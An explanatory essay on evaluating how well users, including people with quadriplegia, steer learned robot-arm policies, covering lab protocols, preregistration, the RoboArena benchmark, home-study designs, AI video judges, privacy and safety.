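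Every operator gets the same written instructions and the same practice session, with scenes and goals that don't appear in the test. The researchers publish the instructions and define "newcomer" in advance. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* classed people who had recorded fewer than 20 demonstrations as novices and those with at least 50 as experienced.

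The robot and the room have to stay the same throughout the study. *BlenDAgger* compared ways of correcting a policy that normally keeps learning from corrections, but it gave all participants a version trained on an expert's data, so their own corrections didn't change the policy they used. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in none of 8 from the same starting scenes after someone reorganised the lab. An operator tested that day would have seemed unable to steer the robot. A few trials with fixed commands every morning would catch such a change, and overlaying a stored photo on the camera image helps to put objects back in the same place.

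People who don't know which condition each trial belongs to score the trials from video, with the sound off and the operator out of view. They need precise criteria, because observers can disagree about whether a trial succeeded. Three researchers in Kress-Gazit's group watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate and tip the cup over on the table, and two called it a failure and one a success. The group recommends that someone other than the person who wrote the criteria apply them, because this exposes ambiguities. A second person should also score some of the videos, as a check on the first.

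A study needs one rule for when a trial ends and another for when recruitment ends. The first can change the results considerably. When the TRI team had a robot turn a mug the right way up, the success rate was higher on the real robot than in simulation, but it was similarly low when they cut the real trials off at the simulator's time limit. The second rule is needed because the bound no longer holds if researchers may relabel a failed group as a pilot and start again. With a true pass rate of 80%, the chance that all 14 operators in a group pass is 4%, but the chance of getting at least one such group in three attempts is 13%.

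Preregistration means publishing these decisions, with a date, before the first operator arrives. The plan lists the goals, the standard, the number of operators, the statistical model and the reasons for excluding anyone. *BlenDAgger* excluded one of its 15 participants for reporting the highest level of robot experience on both questions. That is sensible in a study of non-experts, but readers can judge an exclusion better if the rule was published beforehand. The plan should also name one main measure. With eight measures and three comparisons, there are 24 tests. If these were independent and nothing had any effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 71%.

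Finally, the results should include counts and descriptions of the failures. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies that put an energy bar on a tray and succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 trials. When the first policy failed, it was mostly because it couldn't grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. Someone telling the robot where to go could probably have corrected many of the second policy's failures, but few of the first's.

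## How everyday use differs from a laboratory study

The protocol above would measure how well newcomers steer a robot towards goals that someone else chose, in a room that stays the same. People using a robot at home choose their own goals, and nobody resets the scene when something goes wrong. Hardly anyone has measured how well people steer learned policies under these conditions, so we have to infer the likely effect of most differences from related studies.

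### What changes at home

In the protocol, an expert first checks that each goal is achievable. Nobody does this at home, so people will ask for things the robot can't do, sometimes before they have decided what they want. Their success rate should therefore start lower than in the laboratory, but it can rise even if they get no better at steering the robot. Suppose someone makes ten kinds of request equally often. Six work 90% of the time and four never work, so 54% of all attempts succeed. Once the person stops making the four that never work, 90% succeed.

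An everyday user has no instructor. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let participants ask for "more" or "little less" help from a robot arm, and the system's operator turned each request into new settings. Without someone to do this, users would probably succeed less often, at least at first. Without a safety operator, they may also be more cautious about what they try.

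Laboratory participants have nothing to do but watch the robot. Someone who is also cooking will notice the robot's mistakes later than they would, and an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels half a metre if she looks away for two seconds. The delay should hurt spoken corrections most, because they are already slow. No study seems to have measured this effect for a learned policy.

Unfamiliar rooms and objects make the policy itself perform worse, which widens the producibility gap. How they affect steering depends on the channel. The experts in Zhou and colleagues' study could use a joystick to compensate for displaced objects, but words help less if the policy hasn't learned the object's name.

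People will probably step in earlier and keep the robot away from fragile objects when it could break their own belongings. Their success rate and intervention share may both rise as a result, while they ask the robot to do a narrower range of things. This is conjecture, since participants in laboratory studies don't pay for breakages.

Weeks of practice should improve people's steering, but the robot may be learning too. *SARI* (2022) describes an arm that learns from repeated interactions, and 9 of the 10 participants preferred this arm to the other ways of sharing control. If success with such a robot rises over a month, we can't tell from the success rate alone whether the person, the robot or both have learned. As the novelty fades, people probably give lower ratings and make fewer attempts. Their success per attempt could still rise, because they keep making the requests that work and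 drop the rest.

Other people in the room probably make steering harder. *Helping People Through Space and Time* points out that users' goals can conflict, and that who sets the robot's goal affects what help it can give. If a partner says "leave it on the counter" as the bowl nears the sink, a log that doesn't separate the two speakers will show a steering failure. But a second person might also notice a mistake the first missed.

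Finally, most people can put a bowl in the sink by hand in ten seconds, so they have little reason to try a third phrasing of a command. They will abandon attempts that a laboratory participant would finish, which lowers success per attempt. If they stop using the robot, no further failures are recorded. Someone who can't use her arms has much worse alternatives. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* cites an expert user of a robotic arm who said that bringing a piece of fruit to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes. Someone in that position might gladly use a policy even if she had to correct it ten times.

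### A case study in one man's home

Zhou and colleagues tested their joystick system in the home of the man with quadriplegia mentioned earlier. He was 40 and had injured his spinal cord 20 years before. He takes part in research on robot arms and rated his experience with both joysticks and robots at 7 out of 7. He operated large joysticks and buttons with his shoulders.

In simulation, shared control raised his success rate by 8.3% and shortened his task times by 16.9%. On the real arm, it made him faster but didn't change his success rate. The paper doesn't list his tasks or the number of trials. If he made six attempts with each method in simulation, as the other participants did, the 8.3% would fit 4 successes in 6 by hand and 13 in 18 with shared control, and one fewer success with shared control would have erased the gain.

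| Workload (0–100) | By hand | Takeover | Agreement-weighted | Equal blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 39.2 | 25.0 | 28.3 | 68.3 |
| Real arm | 27.5 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 44.2 |

He ranked driving by hand first in both settings. This fits his workload ratings on the real arm, but in simulation two of the sharing rules were less work for him, so workload can't be the whole explanation. The paper quotes no comments from him, but Zhou and colleagues suspect that his skill at driving robot arms played a part. Driving the real arm by hand was only about half as much work for him as for the other participants. He had no training in shared control and didn't know which method was active, so the study compared a method he had mastered with three that were new to him.

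One man's view is enough to refute the claim that everyone prefers shared control, but we can't use it to estimate how many people agree with him. We also can't separate the effects of his injury, his experience, the special controller and the home. The home probably mattered least, because the researchers presumably still set the tasks and decided when each trial ended.

A longer study could establish much more about the same man. He could use the robot on eight pairs of days, with a coin toss deciding which day of each pair he steers and which day he drives by hand. If the method made no difference, there would be a 1 in 256 chance that steering was faster in all eight pairs. Steering being faster every time would therefore be strong evidence about him, though still not about anyone else.

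### Do people prefer control to speed?

Zhou and colleagues relate his preference to a study by Gopinath and colleagues. In that study, 17 participants steered a robot arm towards objects on a table, and the robot took a larger share of the motion as it became more confident about which object the person wanted. Participants tried preset levels of help, then adjusted the settings until they were satisfied, which took ten minutes on average. Each person did this for two tasks, for a total of 34 rounds.

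The conclusion that some people preferred control to performance rests partly on 7 of the 34 rounds, in which people were at least one standard error slower with their own settings than with the maximum preset. But each average came from about three trials. If the two settings had been equally fast, chance alone would have produced a gap this large in roughly a fifth of rounds, or six or seven of the 34.

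The second round of adjustments is better evidence. The uninjured participants reduced the robot's help, and their performance then got worse. The four people with spinal cord injuries asked for more help on average, and got faster. So the study supports the claim that some people give up performance to keep control, but it doesn't show that people with spinal cord injuries are especially likely to do so.

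With the customised settings, the difference in completion time between the two groups was no longer significant (p = 0.096). Gopinath and colleagues treat this as equal performance, but with only four injured participants they could easily have missed a real difference. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) reports that 8 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without differed in how they operated an arm and how difficult they found the tasks. Healthy students are therefore a poor substitute for the people who may need such a robot most.

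According to *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, earlier research found that more autonomy made assistive robots more successful and efficient but reduced people's sense of control. People at home who dislike losing control can turn off the robot's assistance. A field study should therefore record how often they do this, because a policy that nobody wants to use will produce few failures even if it is unreliable.

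### Longer deployments and company claims

Zhou and colleagues cite two projects in which a person with quadriplegia controlled a mobile robot at home, one using a wearable interface (Padmanabha and colleagues, 2024) and the other using electrical signals from muscles (Yang and colleagues, 2026). Both kept the user in direct control, so they provide more evidence about teleoperation at home than about steering a learned policy. *Beyond Cybathlon* presents a four-legged assistive robot that can navigate by itself but can't yet handle arbitrary objects without help. Its developers worked closely with one expert operator, and they leave open whether the same controls would suit new users.

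No independent study seems to have counted how often residents or remote staff intervene when a learned policy runs a household robot. A company's own figure would be hard to interpret without the underlying log. If a company reported that its robot worked without help 98% of the time, the other 2% of a 20-minute tidying job would be 24 seconds, long enough for a remote worker to rescue the robot in every job.

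Remote help also makes the policy seem easier to steer than it is. If a resident says "put it in the sink" and the arm turns round, she may not know that a remote operator moved it. Suppose the policy completes 60 out of 100 requests after the first instruction and 15 after the resident corrects it. Remote staff complete another 15, and the other 10 requests fail. The company can truthfully claim 90% success, but the resident got the policy to do what she wanted in only 75 cases. An independent observer would need to know who made each intervention, and why.

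### RoboArena as a middle case

Laboratory benchmarks usually fix their tasks in advance, but *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) lets evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and wording. A server assigns each evaluator two policies without naming them. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions. She then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and explains which she preferred and why.

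The paper reports 612 such comparisons. For research, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, which brought the total to 4,284 trials. By July 2026, RoboArena had grown to 3,883 sessions and 10,783 trials, according to the data vendor Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). All of these trials use one type of arm.

*Assistron* reports RoboArena success rates of 46.95% for π0.5, from 667 trials, and 35.25% for π0, from 1,125 trials. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of successes, so they are probably average progress scores. On that measure, a policy that gets halfway through every task but finishes none would score 50%.

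These scores also depend on which tasks the evaluators choose. *Position* (2026), a paper on training AI models to judge robot behaviour, sorted 723 RoboArena tasks by type. Picking up and placing objects on a table accounted for 427 (59%), and pouring for only 30. Atreya and colleagues expect evaluators to keep testing the limits of what policies can do as policies improve, which is useful for ranking policies, but a resident would ask for the tasks she needs done.

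The evaluators also differ from ordinary users. The paper's contribution list credits 17 people with evaluating policies, and 16 of them are also authors. They know how such robots fail, and they don't need the task done. Evaluators earn credits they can use to have their own policies tested. They give one instruction at the start, then watch until the robot finishes or runs out of time. RoboArena therefore tests how policies respond to first instructions in varied words and scenes, but not how they respond to corrections. It could test corrections if evaluators wrote down a second goal in advance and gave it to both policies at the same point in the task.

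Free choice of tasks creates a statistical problem that home studies share, because a success rate depends on how hard the chosen tasks were. Atreya and colleagues deal with it by assuming several hidden types of task:

P(A beats B) = Σ νₜ × σ(θ_A + ψ_A,ₜ − τₜ) × [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,ₜ − τₜ)], summed over task types t

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. θ is a policy's general ability, ψ is its particular strength or weakness on a type of task, and τ is the difficulty of that type. The weight ν is the share of comparisons that belong to the type. Each term is the chance that A succeeds and B fails. If A succeeds 60% of the time and B 40%, A alone succeeds in 36% of comparisons and B alone in 16%. On a task where they succeed 3% and 2% of the time, both policies fail in nearly every comparison, so the evaluator learns little about which is better.

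RoboArena's rankings agreed better with the full set of 4,284 trials than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. This is some evidence that a small laboratory set is a poor guide to performance in other rooms. However, the full set came from the same tasks as RoboArena's comparisons and included their trials, which gave RoboArena an advantage. *RoboColosseum* (2026) also points out that it is hard to change one factor at a time when evaluators choose everything.

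Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. People at home may care about this too, so a field study should record preferences as well as success.

Volunteers can also distort results. Pertsch (2026) announced in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had seen some evidence of manipulation and had taken steps to protect the benchmark. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay by a roboticist, some teams often didn't complete the evaluations they were assigned. The essay doesn't specify which ones, but if a team's favourite policy won 50% of its comparisons and the team dropped half of the losses, the policy would appear to win 67%.

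### Designs for measuring steering at home

Selective reporting can also happen in a home without bad intent, because people forget to write down small failures.

| Design | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logged commands with stated intentions | Links each command to what the person wanted before she saw the result | Saying the goal aloud interrupts her and may make her next command clearer |
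| Diary | Covers wishes that she never turned into a command | She forgets, or writes only about memorable events |
| Repeated sessions with fixed goals | Separate practice from changes in what she asks for | The researchers choose the goals again |
| Gradual withdrawal of the experimenter | Shows how much she relied on having someone there | She gains practice during the same weeks |

Logging should probably be the core of a study, because it requires no effort from the user. The system could ask for her intention before a random fifth of her commands. Comparing those commands with the other four-fifths would show whether the question changes how well she steers. Some useful measures don't require knowing her goal. *SARI* calculates the share of time in which the person and the robot push in opposite directions, and a rise would suggest that they are working against each other. Nejati Javaremi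 and Argall found measures that correlate with how difficult people find a task and that a computer can calculate during operation.

Researchers need repeated sessions because a person's success rate in free use can fall even as they improve. Suppose that in the first month, 80% of a man's requests are easy, and he succeeds in 90% of those and 30% of the hard ones. His overall rate is 78%. By the third month he succeeds in 95% of easy requests and 45% of hard ones, but he has become more ambitious and 60% of his requests are now hard, so his overall rate has fallen to 65%. A weekly session with the same ten goals would show the improvement.

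Withdrawing the experimenter works best in stages. She sits in the room for the first week, then moves next door, then watches by video, and finally researchers rely on the logs alone. Researchers can separate the effect of her absence from the effect of practice by staggering the schedule. If half of the households lose the experimenter after two weeks and the other half after four, researchers can use the third week to compare households that have had equal practice but differ in whether they still have an experimenter.

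Of the four, only a diary records what people did by hand because asking the robot seemed pointless. An evening prompt such as "What did you consider asking the robot today, but didn't?" would help people report these cases with less effort than a full record of the day.

### Scoring a goal that only the user knows

In *Assistron*'s laboratory study, the researchers could compare the final scene with a picture of the goal. There is no such picture at home. Instead, the person can record her goal before she acts, without the robot hearing, and give a verdict as soon as the robot stops. Researchers need both the recorded goal and the verdict because the two may not match.

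Suppose a user says she wants a robot to put a bowl in the sink. If the bowl ends up there but she is unhappy, she may have left something out of her request. If it ends up on the counter and she says "that's fine", she has settled for less. Counting only her verdict would make a robot that ignores instructions look steerable, while counting only whether the result matched her request would penalise a robot that did something she liked better. If she changes her mind halfway, the evaluator should log the first attempt as withdrawn and start a second one. Otherwise, a robot that correctly follows the new instruction fails on the old goal.

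What she does later provides a check on both. If the robot leaves the bowl on the counter and she moves it to the sink a minute later, its new position shows what she wanted. This works less well for someone who can't move the bowl herself, though she may ask a carer to do it.

Researchers may be tempted to let an AI model score hours of home video. *FailBench* (2026) warns that earlier evaluations of such judges each relied on a single source of data, so the published accuracies might not carry over. It compares 13 judges on 14 independent sources, but a home study should still check its judge against the resident's own verdicts on a sample of attempts. If the judge accepts a share s of real successes and a share f of failures, researchers can correct its result:

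true success rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

For a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, true rates of 40% and 80% become reported rates of 48% and 76%. Without the correction, the difference between the poor system and the good one would appear to be 28 percentage points instead of 40.

### Control, privacy and safety

A field study lacks the matched scenes that make laboratory comparisons precise. Researchers can recover some of that precision by randomising the interface from day to day within each household, but not all of it, because household tasks such as washing dishes also vary from day to day. A staged apartment is a compromise, but even that is expensive. The roboticist's essay on leaderboards describes a competition in which about 60 teams submitted entries and the organisers briefly evaluated three of them in the real world.

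Privacy limits the data further. The robot's cameras may record visitors who never agreed to take part, as well as letters, medicines and private conversations. Recording only while the robot is active reduces this, but it misses the moments when someone considered using the robot and decided against it. Residents should be able to delete clips, and they may be more likely to delete embarrassing ones. If the system counts deletions, researchers can still calculate a range for the success rate. For example, if 100 attempts include 70 recorded successes, 20 recorded failures and 10 deleted clips, the true success rate is between 70% and 80%.

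Safety measures can also change the result. In RoboArena, a specially trained person tests each new policy before it goes to evaluators, and intervenes if it might damage the robot. In a home, researchers might instead limit the arm's speed and exclude knives and hot pans. But a slower arm is easier to steer, because it moves less before a correction takes effect. Researchers should therefore report the speed limit with the success rate, and repeat some of the weekly goals at the robot's normal speed with a safety operator present. Residents also need a stop button they can reach in their usual position, which for someone with quadriplegia might be one pressed with a shoulder.
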